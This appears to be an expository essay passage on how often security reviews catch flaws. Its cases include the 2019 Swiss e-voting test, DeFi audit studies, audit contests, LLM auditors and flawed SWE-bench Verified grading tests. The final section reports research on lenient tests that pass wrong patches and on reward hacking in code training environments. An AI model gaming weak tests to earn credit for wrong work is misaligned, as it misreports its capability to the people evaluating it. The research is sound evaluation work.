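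The organisers' final report, the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Vote électronique* (2019), shows that few registrants did much testing. The test drew 3,186 registrations from 137 countries, but only 1,090 people or teams logged in, 822 people obtained test voting papers, and 80 people sent in a total of 173 reports. Swiss Post accepted 16, all about minor departures from good practice, and paid 2,000 francs in total.

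When the test ended, Swiss Post's *Ballot box not hacked, errors in the source code* (2019) said that around 3,200 international experts had made targeted attacks on the system. That was an exaggeration, because about two-thirds of those who registered never logged in, and the final report assumes that some participants were interested citizens rather than experts.

### What the researchers found in the code

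Swiss Post released the source code on 7 February, before the test began. People who wanted official access had to agree not to publish a flaw until at least 45 days after their last exchange with the owners about it. Someone soon put a copy online without those terms.

Sarah Jamie Lewis, who ran a Canadian privacy nonprofit, and the cryptographers Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague used that copy. In *Ceci n’est pas une preuve* (2019), they state that they did not officially enrol in the test. They don't say why, but the unofficial copy left them free to publish without accepting Swiss Post's conditions. They coordinated publication with Swiss Post and the Federal Chancellery, the government office that authorises online voting.

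Their first paper, dated 12 March, was about the proof of shuffling. A server starts this proof by committing to certain secret numbers, which means that nobody else can see them and the server is not supposed to be able to change them later. The method prevents such changes only if nobody knows a hidden relationship between some of the public numbers it uses.

Scytl's code let each server generate those public numbers itself, and the server calculated the hidden relationship in the process. Security then depended on the program erasing that relationship from memory. A dishonest operator could keep it, alter votes during the shuffle and still produce a proof that looked valid. The fix was to generate the numbers by a public method that rules out a hidden relationship, and to have the auditors check that the servers had followed it.

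Lewis and colleagues supplied fake proofs that passed the official check. One of their two methods needed information leaked from voters' computers, while the other needed no leak but worked only with certain election settings. Thomas Haines and Rolf Haenni independently found the same flaw.

Scytl's formal proof did not reveal the problem because it assumed that the shuffle was sound. Honest use could not reveal the flaw either, as with Zcash's missing equation.

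The second paper, Lewis, Pereira and Teague's *How not to prove your election outcome* (2019), came out the day after the test closed and described a flaw in the proof of decryption. In a live proof, the checker asks an unpredictable question. Without a live checker, the program computes the question by hashing the whole statement it is about to prove. Scytl's code left part of the statement out of the hash, so a dishonest server could complete the proof first and then choose the missing part to fit.

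This flaw was harder to exploit. The attack the researchers described needed information from the voter's computer, and it would turn a valid vote into nonsense, not into a vote for someone else. Officials would probably notice the strange votes, but the formal check would still pass. The decryption proof in Scytl's security report appears to be correct, according to Lewis and colleagues, but the specification and the program used a different one.

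The same mistake affected the codes that voters checked. Lewis, Pereira and Teague's *Addendum to How not to prove your election outcome* shows that malicious software on a voter's computer could submit a nonsense vote and fake the proof that the vote matched its codes. The voter would still see the right codes. This flaw in individual verifiability mattered more immediately, because four cantons were already relying on that feature.

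### Two groups with different questions

Swiss Post's figures at the end of the test show how differently the two kinds of review turned out.

| | Intrusion test | Reading the source code |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Can an outsider get in and read or change votes? | Does the system work as its designers claim? |
| Reports submitted | 173 | 84 |
| Reports accepted | 16 | 28 |
| Critical flaws | 0 | 3 |

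The researchers found the flaws without having much more time than the intrusion testers. Their first paper appeared 33 days after Swiss Post released the code, and they describe themselves as a small team that spent "a small fraction" of a few weeks on the work. Another month of the same intrusion test would probably not have revealed the flaws in shuffling and decryption, because a tester would have had to take over a server before using it to cheat.

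The flaw in the voters' codes is a partial exception. The rules explicitly allowed participants to defeat those codes, and anyone with test voting papers could probably have tried it from their own computer, but nobody reported such an attack.

At first Swiss Post counted the shuffling flaw among the valuable results of the test and the published code. The final report classed all three serious flaws as outside the test because nobody had demonstrated them by attacking the running system. It also acknowledged that the most valuable reports had come from the source code and recommended considering incentives for such reports in future.

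### Swiss Post's defence

In *Error in the source code discovered and rectified*, Swiss Post accepted that the shuffling flaw could allow undetectable manipulation, but said an attacker would need control of its secured computers and help from several insiders.

Lewis replied that Swiss Post already controlled its own computers. Matthew Green, the cryptographer who had assessed libsodium, told Motherboard that the system was supposed to work without anyone having to trust the voting servers. Swiss Post's answer was relevant to how likely an attack was, but Lewis and Green were right, because the proofs existed to protect voters if the servers' operators were dishonest, and they failed in that situation.

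Swiss Post also disclosed that the shuffling flaw had been known since 2017 and that Scytl had not fully corrected it. So nobody had made sure that the repair worked. Balancer's rounding error had a similar history. The faulty shuffling code was still there when Swiss Post published what it called its "certified source code".

### The authorities respond

The Swiss Federal Chancellery reacted more firmly than Swiss Post. Its *Release of source code leads to discovery of flaw* (2019) announced on 12 March that the new system did not meet the legal requirements and that officials would review how such systems were certified. After the flaw in the voters' codes became known, Swiss Post withdrew the old system from the vote of 19 May. It said it could rule out past manipulation, because the flaw would have produced invalid votes that officials would have noticed when decrypting them.

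The Chancellery then hired outside experts, including Pereira and Teague, to review the old system, and they found more flaws. Swiss Post abandoned that system in July 2019. A committee of federal and cantonal officials later concluded, in the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Neuausrichtung und Wiederaufnahme der Versuche* (2020), that the existing controls and certification had failed to detect the problems. The case is therefore an example of the audit-to-exploit gap in which friendly researchers found the flaws before attackers did. The relevant audit is the certification, which covered the protocol and the software, rather than the intrusion test.

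At least one of the flaws was also in the code for an election then under way in New South Wales, Australia, where the public could not inspect the software.

### The rebuilt system

Swiss Post published a new protocol in January 2021. Under the old rules, the cantons had to arrange independent reviews. The *Federal Chancellery Ordinance of 25 May 2022 on Electronic Voting* requires the Chancellery to commission them instead, with separate examinations of the protocol, the software, the infrastructure and its protection against intruders. The cantons that want to use the system therefore no longer choose its reviewers.

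In 2023 the government licensed four cantons to resume trials, and in June 2025 it extended the licences until the vote of 6 June 2027, according to Swiss Post's *Legal basis*. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Examination of the Swiss Internet voting system*, from June 2025, reported no major finding.

Public intrusion tests have continued alongside these examinations. *Hacker test passed* (Dauner, 2026) describes the latest for Swiss Post. In almost three weeks in July 2026, testers sent 85 reports. Swiss Post confirmed six and paid about 38,000 francs for them. One of the six was of high severity and could have made the voting server unavailable, though it did not endanger votes already cast. Swiss Post also gave 20 selected testers extra ways to examine the system in detail.

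Dauner measures participation by 5,479 internet addresses and more than 403,000 accesses. These figures show that the test attracted attention, but they don't measure how many hours skilled people spent on the parts where a serious flaw might be. The 20 selected testers may well have mattered more than the thousands of addresses.

### American weapons

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, studied several years of security tests on weapons under development. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) describes a two-person team that got into one system in an hour and took full control within a day. In another case, a test team found that only one of 20 flaws from an earlier assessment had been fixed.

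Testers found serious flaws in nearly all of the systems, even though the tests were, in the report's words, "limited in scope and sophistication" (quoted in Gidman, 2018, *Audit*). The Defense Department also had not tested every system. GAO concluded that the department probably knew about only a fraction of the flaws.

CyberScoop reporter Lygaas notes that one system kept out remote users in a penetration test, but not insiders. A summary that mentioned only the remote users would have been accurate but misleading, like Swiss Post's headline that nobody had hacked the ballot box.

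IEEE-USA InSight reports that managers of weapons programmes believed their systems were secure and dismissed some test findings as unrealistic. *DOD Weapon System Cybersecurity*, a GAO official's presentation from May 2019 (Chitikila, 2019), still listed such dismissals among the problems to overcome. The objection is sometimes fair, since testers may receive help that an attacker would not have. But real attackers have other advantages, above all time, so a short test is more likely to underestimate the danger than to exaggerate it.

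### What a time limit does to a clean result

Suppose half of all systems of some type contain a serious flaw, and a group of testers has a 5% chance of finding it each week. In four weeks they would find it about 19% of the time. A clean result would therefore lower the chance of a serious flaw only from 50% to about 45%. A clean result after a year would lower it to about 6.5%. An attacker who searched at the same rate for two years would find the flaw more than 99% of the time.

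These figures apply only to flaws the testers can reach. If the rules keep them away from a flaw, their chance of finding it is zero every week, and even a year of testing that finds nothing leaves the probability at 50%. The flaws in the Swiss shuffling and decryption proofs were almost out of reach in this way, so the rules of the test limited its value more than its four-week length did. Readers of a clean report need to know what the testers could attack as well as how long they had.

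Short tests can still be worth buying because a fixed period lets the buyer set a budget in advance, while an open-ended search has no natural point at which to stop paying. The Swiss authorities were able to set their contribution to the 2019 test, 250,000 francs, in this way.

The test was also more realistic than reading code. Participants attacked a copy of the system set up almost exactly as it would be in a real vote, except that Swiss Post had switched off the automatic blocking of suspicious addresses. When a short test does find a way in, as one did within an hour on the American weapon system, the time limit does not weaken that result.

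The 2019 test may also have helped expose the serious flaws indirectly. Its organisers suspect that the publicity encouraged more people to study the source code.

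## How often reviewed code is exploited, and how much reviewers find

Euler, Balancer and Orchard are well documented because their reviewers missed something. Audited protocols that never lose money don't get post-mortems, so a collection of failures cannot show how often audits fail. Measuring that requires data that also covers protocols that were never exploited. Two research groups have used such data to compare audited and unaudited protocols, and their results seem to conflict. One found that attackers hit the audited ones about a quarter as often, and the other found that having an audit made no reliable difference.

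### Why many victims have had audits

In *SoK*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2022) took a public list of 776 protocols on the Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain blockchains and checked which ones attackers had hit by the end of April 2022.

| | Protocols | Attacked | Share attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audited | 563 | 23 | 4.1% |
| Not audited | 213 | 33 | 15.5% |
| All | 776 | 56 | 7.2% |

Of the 56 victims, 23 (41%) had been audited, compared with 73% of all the protocols on the list. If audits made no difference, about 40 of the victims would have been audited.

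The share of victims with audits also rises as audits become more common, which makes audits look less effective even if each one works as well as before. If the two attack rates stayed the same but 95% of protocols bought an audit, 83% of victims would have had one.

Zhou and colleagues concluded that an audit can cut the chance of an exploit by a factor of four, though they called this a rough approximation. One reason for caution is that they took each protocol's audit status from databases on 20 June 2022, after the attacks they counted. A protocol that hired its first auditor because it had been robbed would therefore appear as an audited victim, which makes audits look less effective than they are. But a protocol that collapsed after an early attack never had the chance to buy an audit, while the survivors had years to do so, which makes audits look more effective. The published figures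 don't show which error is larger.

The list also leaves out most of the known attacks. Zhou and colleagues could match only 56 of their 181 incidents to protocols on it. *DeFi Auditing*, by Feng, Hitsch and colleagues, an overlapping team, also examined 181 attacks from the same four years, but counted a project as audited only if the audit came before the attack. It traced 43 exploited flaws to audited projects and 140 to unaudited ones, so audited projects accounted for just under a quarter instead of 41%. Perhaps protocols prominent enough to be on the public list were also more likely to buy audits.

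Once an attack had begun, a quick reaction seemed to matter more than earlier precautions. Among victims, Zhou and colleagues found no strong evidence that having an audit or an emergency pause function reduced the harm, but they did find less harm where the owners responded well. Of 87 victims that could pause their protocols, 51 did so within 48 hours. Only one did so within the first hour, while Euler's attacker needed only minutes.

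### Riskier protocols buy more audits

Developers choose whether to have a protocol audited, and that choice may be related to how dangerous the code is. Landsman and colleagues tried to separate the two. They linked nearly 10,000 audit reports and more than 300 breaches to protocols launched between January 2020 and January 2025. Of the 4,108 protocols in their sample, 46% were audited before launch, and 4% were breached within six months of launch.

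In their first comparison, audited protocols did worse. Their odds of a breach were about 36% higher than those of unaudited protocols, although the evidence for a difference was weak. (For rare events, odds are close to probabilities.)

Audits are unlikely to cause breaches. The likelier explanation is that riskier protocols are more likely to be audited. Audited protocols typically held about four times as much money at launch as unaudited ones. They were also twice as likely to use oracles, which feed outside information such as prices into a contract, and to run on several blockchains. A large, complicated protocol is a more attractive target and has more places where a flaw can go unnoticed. Landsman and colleagues compare this to the link between police stations and crime, which exists because cities build stations where crime is high.

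Selection can also make audits look more effective than they are. A careful team may write better code and be more willing to pay for an audit, so its protocol would be safer than average even if the auditors found nothing. This could explain part of the fourfold difference that Zhou and colleagues found, since they did not adjust for any differences between the two groups.

To make a fairer comparison, Landsman and colleagues used propensity score matching. They estimated each protocol's probability of buying an audit from its size, type, funding and other features, then paired audited protocols with unaudited ones that had a similar probability. This produced 1,425 pairs, and the two groups no longer differed noticeably on the recorded features.

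In the matched sample, audited protocols had about 16% higher odds of a breach, with a 95% confidence interval from 18% lower to 62% higher. This is consistent with audits having no effect, but hard to reconcile with the figures from Zhou and colleagues, which amount to 77% lower odds for audited protocols. The two studies cover different years and protocols, but a benefit that large should have appeared in both.

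Matching can balance only what the researchers recorded. Two lending protocols may have the same deposits, funding and number of followers, while one has simple code and the other has a new liquidation system that worries its developers. If the worried developers are the ones who hire auditors, the matched comparison will still make audits look less useful than they are.

Researchers can get around this problem with an instrumental variable, an outside event that pushes some protocols towards audits but should not affect their safety in any other way. They can then attribute any later change in breaches to the audits. In August 2022 the FBI advised investors to check whether a protocol had been through an independent code audit. Landsman and colleagues expected the advice to matter most to protocols governed by token holders' votes, and those protocols did become about 11 percentage points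 more likely to buy an audit.

The result was too imprecise to distinguish a large benefit from a large harm or no effect. The estimated effect on breaches was 0.382, with a standard error (a measure of uncertainty) of 1.582. An estimate normally has to be about twice its standard error before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and here the standard error is about four times the estimate.

Landsman and colleagues are right that their evidence shows no reliable benefit from just any audit, but almost all of the support for this comes from the matching. The finding is an average over more than 100 firms in a market without licences or agreed standards, so a few good auditors could be hidden among many poor ones.

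### Large auditors and good auditors

Landsman and colleagues therefore looked for differences between auditors. They called a firm top-tier if it was among the three with the largest market share over the previous six months, and bottom-tier otherwise. CertiK, PeckShield, Hacken, Halborn, Quantstamp and SlowMist dominated the top tier at various times.

This measures how much business a firm does, which may have little to do with how well its staff read code. OpenZeppelin and Trail of Bits, which both reviewed Balancer, are not among the six, so their audits presumably count as bottom-tier. A small firm that accepts only a few difficult projects a year would also be in the bottom tier.

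The estimated effect of a top-tier audit on breaches is positive with some methods and negative with others. In the table, a positive number means more breaches. The methods use different scales, so the sizes of their estimates are not directly comparable.

| Comparison | Estimated effect on breaches | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All protocols, adjusted for recorded features | +0.371 | 0.181 |
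| Audited protocols only, corrected for the decision to buy an audit | +0.173 | 0.254 |
| Instrumental variable based on ChatGPT's release | −1.710 | 0.323 |

The favourable result depends on an argument about ChatGPT, released in November 2022. Landsman and colleagues reasoned that teams with a public code repository could use it to check more of their own code, and so had less reason to pay a top-tier auditor. Those teams became 17 percentage points less likely to hire one. Their protocols then suffered more breaches than expected from the comparison, which the researchers attribute to the drop in top-tier audits.

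For this to work, ChatGPT must have affected breaches only by changing who hired top-tier auditors, which is hard to believe. If teams used it to check their own code, it directly reduced the number of bugs, which would have hidden a benefit from top-tier audits. But ChatGPT may also have encouraged developers to write code too quickly, or helped thieves study public code, and either would make losing an auditor look more dangerous than it was. Only 7% of the protocols in the full sample had a public repository, so the estimate probably depends on a small number of breaches.

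A second instrument, based on how common token-holder voting was on each blockchain, also linked top-tier auditors to fewer breaches. But in Landsman and colleagues' simpler comparisons, over periods from 30 days to a year after launch, clients of top-tier firms never had significantly fewer breaches, and in the first 30 days they had slightly more.

In the main ChatGPT analysis, the estimated effect of top-tier audits on the size of losses is not statistically significant (−5.488, standard error 5.145), although the paper's text describes it as a significant reduction. The effect is significant only in a smaller sample of protocols launched within six months of ChatGPT's release. These studies offer weak support for choosing an auditor by market share, and none of them measured the quality of the auditors' work.

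### Bounties after launch

The evidence on bug bounties is more consistent, but it has a timing problem. Landsman and colleagues followed protocols month by month and estimated that those with a bounty had a 0.4 percentage point lower chance of a breach. When they compared each protocol's months with and without a bounty, the difference was 1.7 points. Using ChatGPT's release as an instrument again, they estimated a reduction of 28 points. A typical protocol's risk cannot fall by that much, since only 4% of protocols suffer a breach in the first six months.

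Even the smaller estimates may be too high, because victims often start a bounty after a breach. Landsman and colleagues found that a breach raised the probability of starting one within six months by 15 to 20 percentage points, from about 10%. For such a protocol, the breach falls in a month without a bounty and the bounty covers the quieter months that follow, so the bounty would seem to help even if it led nobody to read the code.

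Protocols also become safer with age. Nearly 80% of the recorded breaches happened within six months of launch, and only 4% of protocols had a bounty before launch. The controls listed for the monthly comparison do not include a protocol's age, so part of the apparent benefit of bounties may come from protocols getting past their most dangerous period.

Payments to researchers are more direct evidence that bounties catch flaws. In *Demystifying Exploitable Bugs in Smart Contracts*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues collected published accounts of flaws in live contracts from the first half of 2022. They kept 44 that an ordinary user could have exploited. Attackers had used 28 of them, causing losses of about $265 million. Researchers had reported the other 16 and earned about $14 million, including a single payment of $10 million.

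Bounty hunters do find serious flaws in code that already holds money, as one did at Balancer in 2023. The 44 cases don't show what share of flaws bounty hunters catch, because the sample contains only flaws that somebody wrote about. Nobody claimed the million dollars Euler offered, so a large reward doesn't guarantee a report.

### What thieves used against audited protocols

Beyer examined 218 thefts that occurred between January 2022 and March 2026 and cost about $7.76 billion. Protocols with at least one public audit suffered 105 of the thefts (48%) and about 55% of the losses. A contract audit cannot prevent a theft that happens because an employee gives away a password.

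These percentages cannot measure how well audits work, because the data do not include audited protocols that were not exploited. The 55% figure also depends heavily on one event. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.43 billion from the exchange Bybit by tricking the people who approved its transfers. That was a third of all losses at audited protocols, and without it, audited protocols' share of total losses falls to about 45%.

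Beyer argues that most of the audited victims failed for reasons outside a conventional audit, and lists the twelve largest cases.

| Cause | Cases | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen keys | Poloniex, Harmony, Heco/HTX, Orbit | $407 million |
| Deceived staff | Bybit | $1,430 million |
| Stolen cloud credentials | Mixin | $200 million |
| Forged proofs in a bridge's infrastructure | BNB Bridge | $586 million |
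| Votes bought with borrowed money | Beanstalk | $181 million |
| Flaws in contract code | Euler, Nomad, Fei/Rari, Qubit | $547 million |

According to the paper's text, nine of the twelve cases fell outside audit scope, but its list supports only eight. Fei/Rari lost $80 million through reentrancy, a well-known code flaw in which an outsider calls a contract again before it has finished updating its records. Auditors routinely look for this flaw. Even so, the four code flaws account for only about 16% of the money lost in these cases.

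Counting eight may still be too generous to auditors. Beanstalk's attacker borrowed enough votes to briefly control the protocol, and the rules for counting votes were part of the protocol's design. A reviewer who studied users' incentives could have asked what would happen if someone borrowed votes.

Beyer also writes that when a contract flaw directly caused a loss, either the attacked code differed from the code auditors had read or the flaw was outside the audit's scope. One of the examples, Euler, doesn't fit, because Sherlock had reviewed the faulty function. Beyer works at Oak Security, an audit firm, and audit firms benefit if people blame losses on something other than audits. The main point still holds, since reviewing contract code could not have kept Poloniex's keys safe.

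The same paper compares the thefts with 23,818 findings from the public reports of 22 audit firms. Logic errors, poor code quality and unchecked inputs make up about 38% of the findings but caused less than 4% of the losses. Stolen keys, deception and compromised suppliers caused about 47% of the losses and hardly appear in the reports.

Beyer attributes this mismatch to the narrow scope of audits, which explains why auditors rarely report weak key management but not why logic errors cost so little. One possible reason is that auditors find many logic errors before launch. But the same pattern of many reported logic errors and few thefts that used them would appear if auditors reported only harmless errors, so the comparison can't show how effective auditors are.

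Reading the reports of protocols that thieves later attacked gives a better idea of what went wrong. Feng and colleagues did this for 43 audited projects:

- **In 7 cases the report mentioned the flaw.** Owners had fixed it in two of them and partly fixed it in another, yet attackers still exploited it. Three owners had not dealt with it, and the outcome of the last case was unclear.
- **In 11 cases the auditors had looked for that kind of flaw and missed it.** These are the clearest failures of reading.
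- **In 25 cases the report did not mention the flaw.** The auditors may have overlooked it, or the client may not have asked them to read that part of the system.

So auditors missed the flaw in between 11 and 36 of the 43 cases, depending on how many of the 25 were in scope. That range is too wide to settle whether clients need better auditors or wider scopes. The first seven cases show that even when the report is correct, someone needs to check that the repair works.

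Feng and colleagues also credit audits with reducing attacks through third parties, because such attacks made up a smaller share of the total at audited projects. Their category includes both stolen keys and scams. Fraudsters have little reason to invite an auditor, so this difference may again reflect which projects buy audits.

### How many people find the same flaw

None of these studies measures a reviewer's catch rate, the probability that a reviewer finds a serious flaw when one exists. Measuring it requires several people to review the same code separately, as they do in an audit contest. Zhang and colleagues studied 113 contests that the platform Code4rena held between April 2021 and June 2022. In each contest, a protocol offered prize money, and anyone could spend three to seven days looking for flaws. Judges then grouped the reports that described the same problem.

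The researchers counted how many entrants had reported each exploitable flaw. Their percentages imply these numbers:

| Entrants who reported the flaw | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 165 | 54% |
| 2 | 66 | 22% |
| 3 to 5 | 47 | 15% |
| 6 or more | 28 | 9% |

More than half of the flaws were each found by only one person. If that person had not taken part, the protocol would probably have launched with a flaw that let users steal from it. Code4rena advertises an average of 70 auditors per contest, according to Landsman and colleagues, so nearly everyone who entered missed the typical flaw.

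Contest entrants differ from hired auditors, though. Some entrants may have looked at the code for only an hour. They also have a reason to skip obvious problems, because the prize for a flaw shrinks as more people report it. Two auditors who spend several weeks on the same code may well find more flaws than two typical entrants.

The counts also give a rough idea of how many flaws nobody found. Because most of the flaws found had only one finder, many others probably had none. Ecologists use this reasoning to estimate how many species a survey has missed, squaring the number of species seen once and dividing by twice the number seen twice. Here that gives 165² ÷ (2 × 66), or about 206 missed flaws. On this estimate, the contests found about 60% of the exploitable flaws in the code.

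The formula usually gives a minimum, but it assumes that people search independently and report everything they find. The shrinking prizes may have reduced how many people reported each easy flaw, which would make the estimate of missed flaws too high. The 60% is therefore only a rough guide, but it suggests that dozens of competing readers can miss a substantial share of serious flaws.

Some types of flaw, such as price manipulation, were especially hard to find. In price manipulation, a user distorts the price that a protocol relies on and then trades or borrows at that false price. Three-quarters of these flaws had only one finder. Zhang and colleagues looked separately at flaws that the automated tools of the time could not detect. Price manipulation made up 6% of those found in contests (16 cases) but 34% of those found in live contracts (12 cases), where it was the most common type.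 The numbers are small, but reviewers seem to have been worst at finding the type of flaw that thieves used most.

Errors in financial calculations showed the opposite pattern, making up 27% of the contest flaws in this group and 9% of those in live contracts. Contests may catch these errors well because a large crowd is likely to include someone who understands the calculation.

Zhang and colleagues reviewed 37 published methods for finding flaws automatically and judged that about 80% of the exploitable flaws could not be detected by any of them, even if each tool worked perfectly within its limits. The tools of that time checked general rules, such as whether a number could overflow, but most of the flaws broke a rule specific to one kind of business, as Euler's donation function did.

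### AI reviewers and flaws that are already known

Researchers can measure a reviewer's catch rate directly by providing code with known flaws. Landsman and colleagues did this with two OpenAI language models. They collected flawed contracts from public sources, told each model to act as a security auditor, and asked it to find, explain and repair the flaws.

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
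| Known flaws found | 62.5% | 84.2% |
| Reported flaws that were not real | 18.3% | 11.9% |
| Repairs that worked | 54.8% | 77.6% |

Both models are now old, and newer ones can do much more, as the discovery of the Orchard flaw showed. The improvement between the two is still evidence that an AI reviewer's catch rate can rise quickly.

The scores probably overstate how well these models would do in a real audit. The flaws were well-known types, such as reentrancy and numerical overflow, which older tools could already detect. The contracts also came from public repositories and test collections, so the models may have seen some of them, with explanations, during training. An 84% catch rate on these flaws does not imply a similar rate on a new lending protocol whose rules nobody has written about.

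### What another reviewer adds

Owners often hire more reviewers to reduce the risk of a missed flaw. If each reviewer independently has a one-in-three chance of catching a particular flaw, one reviewer misses it 67% of the time, and five reviewers all miss it about 13% of the time (two-thirds to the fifth power).

Assuming that reviewers catch flaws independently of one another is a strong assumption. Suppose instead that half of all flaws are of a kind no reviewer thinks to look for, and that each reviewer catches two-thirds of the rest. Each reviewer still catches one flaw in three on average, so testing them one at a time would not reveal the difference. But extra reviewers now help much less, because they all miss the same half.

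| Number of reviewers | Chance that all miss a flaw, if independent | Chance that all miss it, with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 44% | 56% |
| 5 | 13% | 50% |
| 10 | 2% | 50% |

If half of all codebases contain a serious flaw, five clean reports from independent reviewers lower the chance that a codebase has one to about 12%. If the reviewers share the blind spot, the chance is still about 33%, and adding any number of reviewers with the same blind spot would reduce it only slightly. If all five always catch or miss the same flaws, the last four reports don't lower the chance any further.

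The contest results look more like the blind-spot column than the independent one. Many flaws had only one finder, but 28 had six or more. If every flaw had been equally hard to find, almost none would have had that many finders when so many had only one. Flaws differ greatly in how hard they are to find, so additional reviewers will often find the easy ones again.

In an extreme case, the lender Compound lost more than $80 million through an error in calculating interest. Zhang and colleagues report that the error had survived nine rounds of auditing by leading firms as well as formal verification. If nine reviewers each had an independent one-in-three chance of finding a flaw, all nine would miss it about 3% of the time, so a few such cases should occur by chance among the many protocols with several audits. They would be more common if reviewers shared a blind spot. Some of the nine may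 also never have read the faulty calculation, as happened with most of Euler's auditors.

Independent reviews can also miss serious flaws. More reviewing helps a lot when serious flaws are few and reasonably easy to find, but much less when there are a million obscure ones, as in Anderson's model.

An owner who can afford two reviews should therefore want reviewers who miss different things, even if neither has the best average score. One might read the code line by line while the other tries to make money from the protocol without looking at the developers' assumptions. Finding out whether two reviewers complement each other requires testing both on the same known flaws and comparing their misses. Landsman and colleagues could have done this with their two models, but they published only the separate scores.

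## SWE-bench Verified: grading tests that human review had passed

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that AI companies widely used from 2024 to measure how well their models fix software. Automated tests grade each attempt. Three software developers separately checked every task before the set was released. OpenAI, which organised the check, announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. It had found flaws in 82 tasks, most of which had tests that reject correct work. Other researchers found many tests that accept wrong work, a fault OpenAI had barely asked its reviewers about.

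### How hidden tests grade a fix

In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the original benchmark from 2,294 problems that developers had already fixed in 12 popular Python projects. The model receives the original problem report, called an issue, and the code as it stood before the fix. It then writes a patch, a set of changes to the code, without seeing the tests.

The grading code runs two groups of tests. One group fails on the old code and passes on the developers' repaired version, so it checks whether the patch solves the problem. The other group passes on both versions and checks that the patch has not broken anything else. A patch counts as a solution only if it passes every test.

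The tests for each problem came from the developers who fixed it. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) points out that these developers wanted to check one particular repair, not to tell every correct patch from every wrong one. Their tests can therefore be too strict, requiring details of the original repair, or too lenient, covering only the cases the developers had in mind.

AI companies also train coding models on tasks of this form, using the test results as the reward. A test that accepts a bad patch inflates the score on a benchmark, and in training it would also reinforce the bad patch.

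### What the 2024 reviewers were looking for

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 developers with Python experience reviewed 1,699 randomly chosen tasks from the original benchmark. The developers first had to pass a screening test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had labelled.

Three reviewers judged whether each task's issue was too vague to make the task fair, and whether the tests that check the repair would reject valid solutions. They rated how serious each problem was from 0 to 3, and OpenAI removed any task that even one reviewer rated 2 or above on either problem. Reviewers could also report other major problems in a free-text field, and OpenAI gave tests that are easy to game as an example.

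In one task, the issue described a library that ignored one of its settings. The hidden test required a warning with the exact wording the developers chose in a later discussion, which the model could not see.

Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks (about 1,160) and chose the final 500 from the remaining 540 or so. GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the final 500.

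The choice of questions suited OpenAI, which used the benchmark to track whether models could do enough work on their own to pose a risk. Overly strict tests would have hidden that ability. Someone checking a reward function would worry more about lenient tests, because a model can exploit them to earn points for wrong work.

### The second look

For its 2026 audit, OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they flagged. OpenAI's percentages imply these numbers:

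| Main problem | Tasks | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand particular details of the original repair | 49 | 35.5% |
| Tests check features the description does not mention | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other problems | 7 | 5.1% |
| Total | 82 | 59.4% |

In one task, a test required a function name that the description didn't mention, so a correct patch that used another name failed. Another task described only one of three faults that the original developers had fixed together, but its tests covered all three.

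OpenAI's summary attributes the whole 59.4% to tests that reject correct work, but in its detailed account that figure also includes faults in the task descriptions. The two categories that clearly concern overly strict tests total 75 tasks, or 54%.

Neither percentage applies to the whole benchmark, because the sample consists of tasks that o3 struggled with. Models often fail tasks that are nearly impossible, so broken tasks are overrepresented in the sample. The 82 tasks make up 16% of all 500, but the total share of broken tasks may be higher because OpenAI did not review the other 362.

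The figure is still higher than an earlier outside estimate. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, were confident that only 5–10% of the tasks were flawed. They checked 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading systems had solved, judged 14 invalid, and extrapolated from those results. OpenAI had more people look at each task, which may explain part of the difference.

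The 2024 review still caught far more flawed tasks than it missed. If all 1,160 removed tasks were flawed and the reviewers missed only these 82, they caught 93%. The real rate was probably lower, since OpenAI expected to have removed some good tasks and never rechecked most of those it kept. But even at 93%, about a sixth of the final set would have been flawed, because most of the original tasks were flawed.

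OpenAI's sample was poorly suited to finding lenient tests because it excluded tasks that o3 solved every time. Lenient tests make a task easier to pass, so o3 would tend to solve such tasks every time.

### Tests that accept wrong work

Yu and colleagues looked for lenient tests directly. They collected 11,041 patches that had passed the benchmark's tests, from the 30 top-ranked AI agents. They used language models to write more tests, first for relevant code that the existing tests never ran. Next they had models write plausible but wrong patches, and added tests to reject any that still passed.

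The stricter tests rejected 2,184 of the patches, or 19.8%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

Some of those patches may have been acceptable. In the main example, a program has to pass a database password to another program as text. The original test used only a password that was already text, so 25 patches passed even though they did not convert other kinds of value. Yu and colleagues count all 25 as wrong, but the issue, as they summarise it, does not mention such values. Their new test may therefore repeat the fault OpenAI found, by checking for something that was not in the description. However, they did use models to find and loosen tests tied too closely to the original repair.

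In *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) warn that extra tests can expose faults but can also reject valid alternatives. They cite a study of 177 patches judged correct, 45 of which differed from the developers' own code. Anyone who tightens a grading script therefore needs to try it on correct solutions too.

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) found that 14 of 49 sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified had tests that passed a patch known to be wrong. Rajan found the same fault in 5 of 20 tasks from R2E-Gym, a collection of training environments. The samples are too small to show which collection is better, but the R2E-Gym result is direct evidence that this fault occurs in reward code as well as in benchmarks.

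Rajan also found that models' success rates were about 14 percentage points higher on the tasks with weak tests than on other tasks that people had rated equally difficult. Wrong patches that passed the weak tests would produce this gap, but those tasks may also have been easier in ways the ratings missed.

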